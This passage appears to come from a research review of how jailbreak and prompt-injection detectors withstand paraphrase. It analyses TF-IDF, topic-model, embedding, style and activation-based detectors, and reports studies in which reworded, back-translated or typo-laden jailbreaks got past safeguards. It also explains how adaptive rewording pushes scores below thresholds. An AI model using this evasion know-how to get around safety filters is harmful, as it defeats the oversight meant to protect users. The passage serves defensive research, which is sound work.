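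The detector caught the reworded attacks more often than the originals, but this doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker who knew the verdicts would keep any original that already passed. The rewording was guided only by the similarity comparison, not by the check against strategies. It may have moved prompts away from the stored examples while leaving their strategy just as visible, or making it more so. The result suggests that adding a second, different kind of check helps against an attacker who knows only about the first, but it is weak evidence about one who can test prompts against the whole system.

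Other studies provide related evidence but don't answer this question. *DecipherGuard* (2025) applied ten types of jailbreak to each of 1,879 unsafe prompts. OpenAI Moderation detected 76.64% of the original prompts and 39.19% of the jailbreaks made from them. This comparison measures the effect of adding a jailbreak strategy, whereas a paraphrase test would compare each jailbreak with a rewording that keeps the strategy. The large drop in detection could come from changes in form that an ordinary paraphrase wouldn't make.

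Waibl and colleagues' test is the best sign so far that detectors can withstand paraphrases written without access to them. Rewording materially changed only one system's score. But the reworded prompts were harmful requests that state their subject openly, and a paraphrase of "how do I pick a lock" still has to mention locks in some way. A writer has much more freedom when rewording a role-play template.

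For prompt injections, the losses depend on the type of attack. In the test of injections written in a calm business tone, the full system in *Beyond Pattern Matching* caught all 18 attacks that tried to send out data, change the model's role or misuse its tools. It caught only three of six that tried to override instructions and one of six that asked for the system prompt. Six attacks per type is a very small sample, and these injections were not reworded versions of the ones in the earlier test, so the figures can't be used to calculate a loss of recall. But they suggest that an average over attack types can hide a type that a detector almost always misses.

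*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares several kinds of detector on harmful and benign requests rewritten with changed wording, persuasive framing or jailbreak-style wrappers. The detectors include text classifiers trained on TF-IDF weights and on sentence embeddings, classifiers trained on the same examples using the activations of 15 language models, and a published activation monitor in its original form.

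A TF-IDF classifier ranked harmful prompts above benign ones better than that monitor did in all 15 models. This shows only that the more elaborate detector lost more performance when prompts were reworded, not that TF-IDF is robust. Classifiers newly trained on the activations at the end of the user's request did about as well as those trained on embeddings, so a language model's internal representation of a reworded request, at least at that point, gave no clear advantage over an embedding of the text.

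A monitor that read the model's activations just before its reply worked better. Mishra and colleagues set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused. It then caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%, though part of this gap arose because the automatic labeling missed refusals with unexpected wording. Each still missed more than half of the harmful prompts. The monitor's score also closely followed the model's decision to refuse, so it would offer little help with a rewording that had already got the model to answer.

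## How each kind of feature changes when a text is reworded

A paraphrase can change a detector's verdict only by changing the numbers that the detector computes from the text. The size of that change depends on the kind of feature. Here is a harmless role-play request in two wordings:

- **A:** You are the captain of a ship. Describe the harbor at dawn.
- **B:** Speaking as a skipper, tell me how the port looks at sunrise.

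A chatbot should answer both in much the same way.

### Words, topics and style

Versions A and B each have 12 words, all distinct except for "the", which occurs twice in A. They share only "a", "the" and "at". Dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both versions gives an overlap of 3 / (11 + 12 − 3) = 0.15. If a word-count detector drops function words, as Rao and colleagues' does, the versions have no remaining words in common, so the cosine similarity of their vectors is 0. Any weight the detector learned for "captain" has no effect on B.

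Suppose a topic model has only two topics, sea stories and computer networks, and ignores function words. The last column of the table assumes that both topics start out equally likely.

| Word | Probability in sea stories | Probability in computer networks | Chance that the word came from sea stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| captain, harbor, dawn (A) | 0.9% each | 0.1% each | 90% |
| ship (A) | 0.8% | 0.2% | 80% |
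| describe (A) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| skipper, sunrise (B) | 0.9% each | 0.1% each | 90% |
| port (B) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 20% |
| speaking, tell, looks (B) | 0.5% each | 0.5% each | 50% |

Averaging over the words gives the share of sea stories in each version:

A: (3 × 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.80

B: (2 × 0.9 + 0.2 + 3 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.58

The paraphrase therefore raises the share of computer networks from 20% to 42%. Slightly over half of the increase comes from "port", which also has a meaning in computing. With "harbor" in its place, the share of sea stories in B would be 70%. The rest comes from the extra neutral words. Real LDA software repeats the calculation with the updated shares until they stop changing. If we ignore the Dirichlet prior, the share of sea stories would then be about 100% in the original and 85% in B, so a smaller gap would remain.

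The style measures change too, although neither version is unusual.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 6 | 12 |
| Share of function words | 7/12 = 58% | 6/12 = 50% |
| Distinct words / total words | 11/12 = 0.92 | 12/12 = 1.00 |

Merging two sentences into one doubled the average sentence length. In a prompt of several hundred words, a single merger would hardly change it.

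### What an embedding is trained to preserve

Developers usually train sentence embeddings on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or two wordings of one statement. A common training loss for a text with vector u and a partner with vector v⁺ is

L = −log( exp(cos(u, v⁺) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(u, vⱼ) / τ) )

where the sum runs over the partner and a batch of other texts, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when u is much closer to its partner than to the other texts. This rewards the network for ignoring differences in wording between partners, so A and B should get similar vectors. Only running a particular model on them would show how similar.

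Published measurements of the cosine similarity between a text and its paraphrase vary a lot. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found that paraphrases typically scored above 0.9, and less when the length changed greatly, while unrelated texts scored near 0. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), reworded mathematical statements from one benchmark scored only 0.64 to 0.72. A cutoff that works for one encoder and one kind of text may therefore fail for another.

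A high similarity also does not guarantee the same meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that funding may be available. Adding "not" left the similarity at 0.98, while an affirmative version that differed by two words scored 0.96. A jailbreak detector could therefore receive almost the same embedding for a request to follow the safety rules and a request not to follow them.

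### Why the threshold matters

Suppose that a detector computes

z = r + 0.5s + 3t

where s is the standardized sentence length, t is the share of computer networks, and r is the contribution of all other features. The weight on t might be positive because many of the training attacks were about hacking. With the average of 15 words and standard deviation of 5 from the earlier example, s is −1.8 for A and −0.6 for B. The paraphrase then raises z by 0.5 × 1.2 + 3 × 0.217, or 1.25. If the threshold is p = 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0, the effect on the verdict depends on r.

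| Other features, r | A | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | z = −0.80, p = 0.31 | z = 0.45, p = 0.61 | Passed, then flagged |
| −4.5 | z = −4.80, p = 0.01 | z = −3.55, p = 0.03 | Passed both times |

The same shift causes a false alarm in the first row but makes no practical difference in the second, so texts that score near the threshold should normally have the highest label flip rates.

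The same reasoning limits how much rewording can change a score based on embeddings. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c), or 0.45 when c is 0.9. A linear classifier's score can change by at most this distance times the length of its weight vector. With a weight vector of length 4, the limit is 1.8, so a prompt whose score z is more than 1.8 from the threshold keeps its verdict. A paraphrase will usually change the score by less, because much of the movement is in directions the classifier weights lightly. An attacker who rewords adaptively, however, favors versions that move the score toward the threshold.

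### Embeddings and topic models under test

Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, tested how well embeddings withstand paraphrase. They had the language model Gemma 3 27B reword the texts in standard benchmarks six times and compared five embedding models' scores on the original and reworded versions. The average score over seven kinds of English task fell by 2.72 points. The largest drop, 5.79 points, was in classification, the task closest to jailbreak detection. The classification dataset was Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages sorted into 77 types of request. With the baseline embedding model, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 85.9%, so errors nearly doubled.

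Frank and Afli suspect that classifiers rely on keywords that the paraphrases remove. Another possible reason is that many of the 77 types are so similar that a slight change in meaning can change the correct type. Only language models checked the English paraphrases, so some of the errors may come from inaccurate paraphrases rather than from the embeddings.

Larger embedding models did not withstand rewording better than smaller ones. Across three sizes of one model, scores on sentence similarity tests fell by between 4 and 6 points, and the smallest model's score fell least. The length of the text may matter more than the size of the model. Scores on the one dataset of long texts, averaging 461 words, did not fall on average, while scores on the eight datasets of short texts fell by between 1.8 and 10.5 points. Many jailbreak prompts are long, so rewording may change their embeddings less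 than it changes those of bank customers' messages, although only one dataset supports this.

The best-known test of topic models is *EvaLDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which trained an LDA model with 120 topics on machine-learning papers. It then replaced 1% of the words in 50 other papers (about 32 of 3,211 words on average), choosing the replacements to promote a topic that ranked tenth. The topic rose to about seventh place on average.

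The topic's share of the paper rose by only 1.7 percentage points, but this changed its rank considerably because many topics had similar small shares. In a detector that used the shares as features, such a small change would matter mainly near the threshold. When the researchers allowed only synonyms from a dictionary, the topic rose by about half a place, so most of the effect came from words that were related in meaning but weren't synonyms.

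Short texts can change much more. In a 111-word news article, replacing "testimony" with "conviction" and "judge" with "prosecutor" moved a topic from tenth to fourth place and raised its share from 2% to 13%. These replacements change the article's meaning, so they are not a paraphrase, and the method assumes full knowledge of the topic model. An ordinary paraphrase changes many more words but doesn't target any topic, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

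More recent work also finds that topic models depend on wording. *Improving Topic Modeling of Social Media Short Texts with Rephrasing* (2025) used language models to rephrase tweets about COVID-19 before fitting topic models, which made the topics more coherent. It describes both LDA and BERTopic as sensitive to word choice, even though BERTopic starts from embeddings. It measured topic quality but did not test whether a tweet kept its topic after rewording.

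### Style in two other tasks

Few studies have directly tested stylistic features on reworded jailbreaks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites a tradition of authorship research holding that an author's style survives paraphrase. It also notes that, as far as its author knew, earlier work in language-model security had used style features only for questions of authorship. The best evidence therefore comes from two other tasks, detecting machine-written text and identifying users from their prompts.

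*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026; first posted in 2025) tests a detector that uses style embeddings, which are trained to place texts by the same author close together whatever their topic. The detector compares a text with 100 examples from the language models in question. For comparison, the study also tests a detector that uses the same examples with ordinary embeddings, which represent meaning, and two detectors that use token probabilities, FastDetectGPT and Binoculars. The table shows the ROC-AUC after different kinds of rewriting.

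| Rewriting of the machine text | Style embeddings | Meaning embeddings | FastDetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| TinyStyler, a model that imitates a given style | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The style detector stayed ahead after both paraphrases, though it had examples that FastDetectGPT and Binoculars lacked. It also held up when the researchers trained the language models themselves to evade detection, scoring 0.97 before the training and 0.96 after. The meaning embeddings hardly changed under paraphrase, but they detected machine-written text poorly from the start, since a text's meaning is little evidence of whether a machine wrote it. Their stability was therefore of little use, like that of a guard model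 that calls everything safe.

The style detector has limits too. The researchers built a system that imitates particular human authors while avoiding detection, and it evaded every detector they tested on single texts. They could distinguish human from machine writing again only when they pooled several texts from one source. A jailbreak detector that judges each prompt separately cannot pool texts in this way.

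In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) tried to tell which of 1,034 users had written a prompt. They took 20 prompts per user from WildChat and compared three kinds of feature. TF-IDF identified the right user 63.0% of the time, embeddings 52.4%, and ten simple style measures, such as sentence length and the share of punctuation, 24.9%. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time.

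A combination of TF-IDF and embeddings identified users with 64.2% accuracy. This fell to 42.9% when a neural network paraphrased the whole prompt, but barely changed when the researchers replaced up to 30% of the adjectives and adverbs with synonyms. Patel and colleagues conclude that a user's identity lies in the choice of words and vanishes completely under paraphrase. That claim is too strong, because accuracy after paraphrasing was still hundreds of times better than guessing, perhaps because users return to the same subjects, which a paraphrase preserves. The combination also gave 70% of the weight to embeddings, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy TF-IDF alone would have lost.

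The researchers also report that style measures separate users better than any other feature, with a d′ of 0.95. But they define d′ with an absolute value, so it doesn't show which group scores higher. The ROC-AUC was 0.276, so strangers' prompts usually scored as a better match than the user's own. The ten measures are probably too noisy for such short texts, half of which have fewer than about 100 characters.

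### Why the findings differ, and what carries over to jailbreaks

The difference arises mainly because rewording can either preserve or remove what the researchers want to detect. A machine-written text is still machine-written after GPT-4o-mini rewords it, and may have even more of a machine's style. When a neural network rewords a user's prompt, it replaces the user's habits with its own.

| | Machine-text detection | User identification | Jailbreak detection |
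|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector looks for | Whether a machine wrote the text | Who wrote the text | An attempt to get a forbidden answer |
| Effect of a machine paraphrase on style | Replaces one machine style with another | Replaces the user's style | Replaces the style of whoever wrote the prompt |

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) also found that paraphrasing machine text didn't help an attacker. It links one detector's scores to lexical diversity and reports that the detector often misclassified formal human prose. Using the events described in a text as features didn't remove the sensitivity to paraphrase, so features more abstract than words aren't necessarily more robust.

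The kind of style feature also matters, since a neural style embedding with 100 reference texts can capture far more than ten hand-made measures. Even so, style can't be fully immune to paraphrase. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) even defines style as whatever a paraphrase changes. The paper trains a style embedding by having a language model reconstruct a human text from its paraphrase, with the embedding supplying what the paraphrase lost. The accuracy of all the style detectors in this study fell as the share of paraphrased texts grew, but it fell much less when the reference examples included paraphrases.

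The user-identification result is probably the better guide to how rewording affects a copied jailbreak template's individual style, such as its slang or recurring phrases, because a paraphrase replaces these just as it replaces a user's habits. Features that follow from the jailbreak's strategy should survive rewording better. For example, a prompt that gives the model a character must still tell the model what to do, as both versions of the ship's captain request do, so commands should remain common after rewording. No one appears to have measured this on jailbreak prompts.

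The machine-text result could apply in a different way if attackers used language models to reword their prompts. A style detector trained on such paraphrases could learn to recognize the models' writing. But many ordinary users also have a chatbot write or polish their prompts, and the detector would raise false alarms on those prompts.

### Changes of form inside trained detectors

A fine-tuned detector learns its own representation of a prompt, which can differ greatly from a general embedding. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, fine-tuned three BERT-type models to sort sentences into four classes: clean, instruction added at the start, instruction added at the end, and obfuscated. They generated 10,000 sentences per class from templates. The obfuscation disguises characters and adds noise, so it is not a paraphrase.

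All three models were about 99% accurate. Mashaido and Das then measured distances between the vectors in the last layer of one of them, DistilBERT. The average distance was 1.71 between two clean prompts and 24.34 between a clean and an obfuscated prompt, but the closest clean and obfuscated prompts were only 1.02 apart. They call this a collapse of the representation and argue that it reveals a weakness that the high accuracy hides.

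The minimum distance is weak evidence, because 10,000 prompts in each class form 100 million pairs and a single odd pair can determine it. The averages are more informative. The distances between clean and obfuscated prompts have a standard deviation of 4.51, which is consistent with about 4% of the obfuscated prompts lying among the clean ones and the rest lying about 25 away. DistilBERT's error rate was 0.7% over four equal classes, which would be 2.8% of the obfuscated prompts if all the errors fell in that class. If the accuracy and the distances come from the same prompts, many of the close prompts may be ones the detector got wrong, and the accuracy would not much overstate how well it separates the two classes.

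Training examples can also cause a detector to react to form. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied linear classifiers that use the activations of six open language models working as agents. The attacks were indirect injections in a conspicuous block of formatted text. A classifier trained in the usual way also flagged a median of 95% of harmless notices placed in the same block. This fell to 11% when the researchers added harmless look-alikes and matching conversations without an injection to the training data. For a TF-IDF classifier, the same change reduced the share flagged from 81% to 4%.

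Kale and Vishwanath also removed the formatting and left the attacker's request in plain text. This is closer to a reworded jailbreak, because the form changes while the request stays the same. In applications that were part of the training data, the improved classifier still caught 96% of these attacks. In new applications it caught only 58% at the default threshold, while the version without the extra examples caught 89%. The improved classifier still separated the plain-text attacks from the matching harmless conversations fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.85, but its scores were lower overall in new applications, so many attacks fell below the threshold.

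Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal state and found that their performance can depend strongly on the prompt template. Some methods separated failed injections from benign prompts more clearly than they separated successful injections from benign prompts, and others did the reverse. Changing a prompt's form could therefore affect two detectors differently even when both use the same language model's internal state.

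## Whether a reworded jailbreak still works on the model

Rewording a jailbreak helps an attacker only if the new prompt gets past the detector and also gets the target model to give the forbidden answer. The model may refuse the new prompt, and the rewording may have removed whatever made the original effective.

### Two conditions for success

The chance that an attack meets both conditions is a product:

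P(pass and answer) = P(pass) × P(answer | pass)

The first factor is the share of attack prompts that the detector lets through. The second is the share of these undetected prompts that get the forbidden answer. The figures in this table are invented.

| Prompt | Passes the detector | Gets the answer if it passes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original jailbreak | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Rewording that keeps the jailbreak intact | 50% | 60% | 30% |
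| Rewording that damages the jailbreak | 50% | 8% | 4% |

Both rewordings cut the detector's recall from 90% to 50%, so they would look equally dangerous in a test of the detector alone. But the attacker succeeds five times as often with the first rewording, and less often with the second than with the original prompts.

The second factor has to be a conditional probability because the prompts that pass are not a random sample of the attacks. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives an example with a filter based on a model's internal harmfulness score. Of 100 harmful requests in jailbreak wrappers, 27 worked on a Llama model. The filter blocked 42.5% of the 73 attacks that failed but only 14.8% of the 27 that worked. So 65 prompts passed, and 23 of these worked:

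0.65 × (23/65) = 23%

Using the overall success rate of 27% as the second factor would give 0.65 × 0.27, or about 18%. The error is larger for a stricter filter that blocked 80.8% of the failed attacks and 29.6% of the successful ones. With that filter, 19% of the attacks both passed and worked, but this calculation gives only 9%.

The filter did worst on the attacks that mattered most because the wrappers lowered the harmfulness score of harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues' monitor has a similar weakness, since its score closely followed the model's decision to refuse. A detector that uses only the text of a prompt may avoid the target model's blind spots, but we can't assume that it does.

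*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also distinguishes block rates from attack success. Its fluent attacks succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguard. A guard model cut this to 3%, but with five of the other six safeguards the rate stayed within the margin of error of 74%. One of those five, a filter that looks for improbable text in short windows, left it at 72%.

The same study shows how easily a test can mismeasure the second factor. The language model used as a grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, most of them from attacks that had worked. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defense.

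### Both factors in one adaptive test

Chang and colleagues report enough to calculate both factors for the adaptive rewording of 1,440 jailbreak prompts. They targeted ChatGLM3-6B, an open model they chose partly because its own safety protection is weak.

| Prompts | Pass the input check | Get the answer if they pass | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.9% | about 71% | 4.9% |
| Reworded | 3.3% | 42% | 1.4% |

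The comparison with stored jailbreaks missed 232 of the reworded prompts, and the check against known strategies then caught 184 of these. Only 20 of the remaining 48 worked on the model.

Chang and colleagues suggest that making a prompt less similar to known jailbreaks may weaken the features that made it effective. The fall from 71% to 42% is probably too large to be due to chance, but a different mix of attacks could also explain it. Some types of attack work better than others, and the 48 reworded prompts that passed may come from different types than the roughly 99 originals that passed. Sending both versions of all 1,440 prompts to the model with the detector switched off would show how much the rewording itself weakened them.

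### Paraphrased jailbreaks on GPT-3.5

In 2023, Shen and colleagues paraphrased some of the jailbreak prompts they had collected and tested the paraphrases on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. That model is now obsolete, so the results are of historical interest, but few other studies have measured how paraphrasing affects whether real jailbreak prompts work.

The same prompts had worked well on earlier versions of GPT-3.5. In June 2023, prompts from the largest groups of jailbreaks got answers to 67% of forbidden questions on average, and the best one succeeded 99.7% of the time. In November, the average fell to 10.3% and the best prompt reached 47.7%. The new version even refused simple arithmetic questions accompanied by one of these prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts, which would act much like a detector.

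They then reworded the prompts in two ways, by machine translation into another language and back, and by having a language model paraphrase them under two different instructions.

| Version | Average success | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Translated and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Paraphrased, first instruction | 37.6% | 68.7% |
| Paraphrased, second instruction | 35.9% | 71.4% |

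Nobody outside OpenAI could see which prompts the safeguard had stopped, so the experiment measures only the product of the two factors. That product can't be larger than either factor, because both are probabilities. If the safeguard did act as a separate filter, the best paraphrase must have obtained an answer at least 71% of the time when it passed, so that jailbreak clearly still worked after rewording.

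The same version of GPT-3.5 answered 41.6% of the questions when Shen and colleagues asked them without a jailbreak prompt, partly because the set includes legal and financial questions that the model often answered. An average jailbreak prompt therefore made an answer less likely, and even after paraphrasing it did slightly worse than no jailbreak. The threefold rise in average success is good evidence that rewording got prompts past the safeguard, but poor evidence that the paraphrased prompts overcame the model's safety training, except for the best ones.

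Shen and colleagues also counted how many paraphrases it took to beat the original prompt's success rate. The average was between eight and nine. For the best prompt, it was about 3.3 with translation or the first instruction, and about 1.6 with the second instruction. If the reported rates come from the paraphrases that beat the original, they overstate what a single blind paraphrase would achieve.

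Random typing errors also raised average success, to between 27% and 39%. Such errors hardly change a prompt's meaning or strategy, so the safeguard probably depended on close matches with known wording.

### Rewriting prompts as a defense

An operator can also reword prompts to try to make jailbreaks fail. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) tests one such defense, called style neutralization. GPT-4.1, a large OpenAI model, rewrites each prompt in a neutral tone before the target model sees it.

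To test the defense, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each of 512 harmful prompts from three benchmarks in eleven emotional or social tones. They tested 16 models. The table shows attack success for the original, styled and neutralized prompts. The averages are simple means across the 16 models.

| Benchmark | Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | Original | 3.8% | 4.9% |
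| | Styled | 16.7% | 28.8% |
| | Neutralized | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | Original | 49.4% | 32.1% |
| | Styled | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| | Neutralized | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| HarmBench | Original | 2.5% | 10.4% |
| | Styled | 19.5% | 36.1% |
| | Neutralized | 5.5% | 11.0% |

The defense lowered attack success for every model on every benchmark. Panda and Rai argue that this is causal evidence that style itself, rather than a side effect of paraphrasing, drives much of these attacks' success.

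If the defense removed only the added style, jailbreak success should return to about the level of the original prompts. On average, it nearly did on HarmBench and ended slightly higher on MultiJail. But on JailbreakHub, success fell far below the original level for all 16 models, so the rewriting must have removed something already in the original prompts. GPT-4.1 may have softened the requests or dropped harmful details. If the sample included jailbreak templates, GPT-4.1 may also have dropped the jailbreak strategy.

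The study also seems to give styled prompts more chances to succeed than the originals. Over all models, individual styles succeed between 2.6% and 6.9% of the time on MultiJail and between 2.3% and 13.8% on HarmBench. These rates are far below the averages of 28.8% and 36.1% in the table, which probably count a prompt as successful if any of its eleven styled versions worked. If so, the original prompt had one chance and the styled prompt had eleven. If each version had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of eleven would succeed 43% of the time, whatever the tone. Neutralizing could undo this increase just by turning eleven varied prompts into near-copies that succeed or fail together.

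Tone probably has some effect, since success rates on HarmBench differ sixfold between styles, but the neutralization results can't show how large it is. The test would be much stronger if the researchers also neutralized the original prompts, to see how much the success rate falls when there is no added style to remove, and if people checked whether each neutral version still asks for the same thing.

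*Breaking the Assumptions* found no such benefit from a defense that rewrites each prompt seven times, tries to preserve its meaning, and takes a majority vote over the results. Average attack success across six models rose from 13.3% to 16.0%, which could be due to chance. Many of the attacks were role-plays or hypothetical scenarios, where the strategy is part of the content and a faithful rewrite keeps it. The comparison with style neutralization is loose because the attacks and models differ, but the result fits the suspicion that GPT-4.1 changed more than tone. It also suggests that many fluent jailbreaks would still work after an attacker paraphrased them.

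Panda and Rai do not report how much computation neutralization takes or how it affects harmless prompts. The added computation could be considerable, since every prompt needs an extra call to a large model, even when the model being protected has only half a billion parameters. The rewriting could also remove details that matter to an honest user. For example, someone distressed about a medical symptom may need a gentler answer than someone who asks the same question out of curiosity. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), nearly every jailbreak defense tested lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks in at least one setting, and a perplexity filter did the least damage. Panda and Rai also acknowledge that they did not test attacks adapted to their defense.

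### Changing the amount of figurative language

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, studied which elements of a literary style make a jailbreak work. They compared 1,197 harmful requests in prose with 1,200 versions in verse, written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. The target model, Qwen3-14B, gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose requests and 46.9% of the poems. They had instructed DeepSeek-R1 to disguise each request while preserving its intent, so the poems differ from the prose in more than form.

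The researchers then ran ablations on 30 pairs of prose and verse. They removed one poetic device at a time from poems that had worked, and added it to prose the model had refused. In the examples they show, using more or less figurative language did not change whether the response was safe. Across all the devices they tested, changing one device altered the safety label in about 16% of cases, or roughly 5 of 30.

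Removing rhyme, for example, made the model refuse 5 of the 30 poems, and adding it made 7 of the 30 prose requests succeed. The researchers attributed those 7 successes to word choice rather than rhyme, because they had to change some of the explicit vocabulary to make the lines rhyme. The neutralization results could also reflect changes in word choice rather than style.

Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that no single device is necessary or sufficient and that many small irregularities add up. The first claim is well supported for this model, but the second is harder to establish with 30 pairs. The figurative-language result is even narrower because the published examples are variants of a single prompt. The researchers think figurative language contributes to the combined effect even if changing it alone makes no difference.

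### What a style detector can rely on

The two studies have different implications for a detector that relies on style. If Panda and Rai are right, the style of these attacks is part of what makes them work, so an attacker who adopts a neutral tone to get past the detector loses most of the benefit. The detector would therefore be useful even though it is easy to evade. On Llama-3.1-8B and HarmBench, it would reduce the attacker's success rate from 19.5% to 5.5%, even if every neutral version passed.

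However, the detector would also raise many false alarms, because ordinary users are often polite, worried or angry. Neutralization handles these users better, since a harmless prompt in an emotional tone still gets an answer. If the drop in success came from lost content instead, an attacker could evade the detector by changing the tone and keeping the content, with little loss of success.

Figurative language looks like a poor feature for a detector to rely on, because an attacker may be able to change the detector's score by adding or removing it without affecting the model's answer. P(pass) would then rise while P(answer | pass) stayed the same, as in the second row of the invented example.

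A detector could instead learn to recognize verse as a whole, which seems easy. Sorokoletova and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen's attention patterns, which record how strongly the model draws on each part of the prompt as it generates a response. The classifier distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Similar classifiers for predicting whether a response would be unsafe were only about 66% accurate within each format, so recognizing the style gave little indication of which attacks would work. All the poems in the study contained harmful requests, so the 98.5% figure doesn't show whether a classifier could tell a harmful poem from a harmless one.
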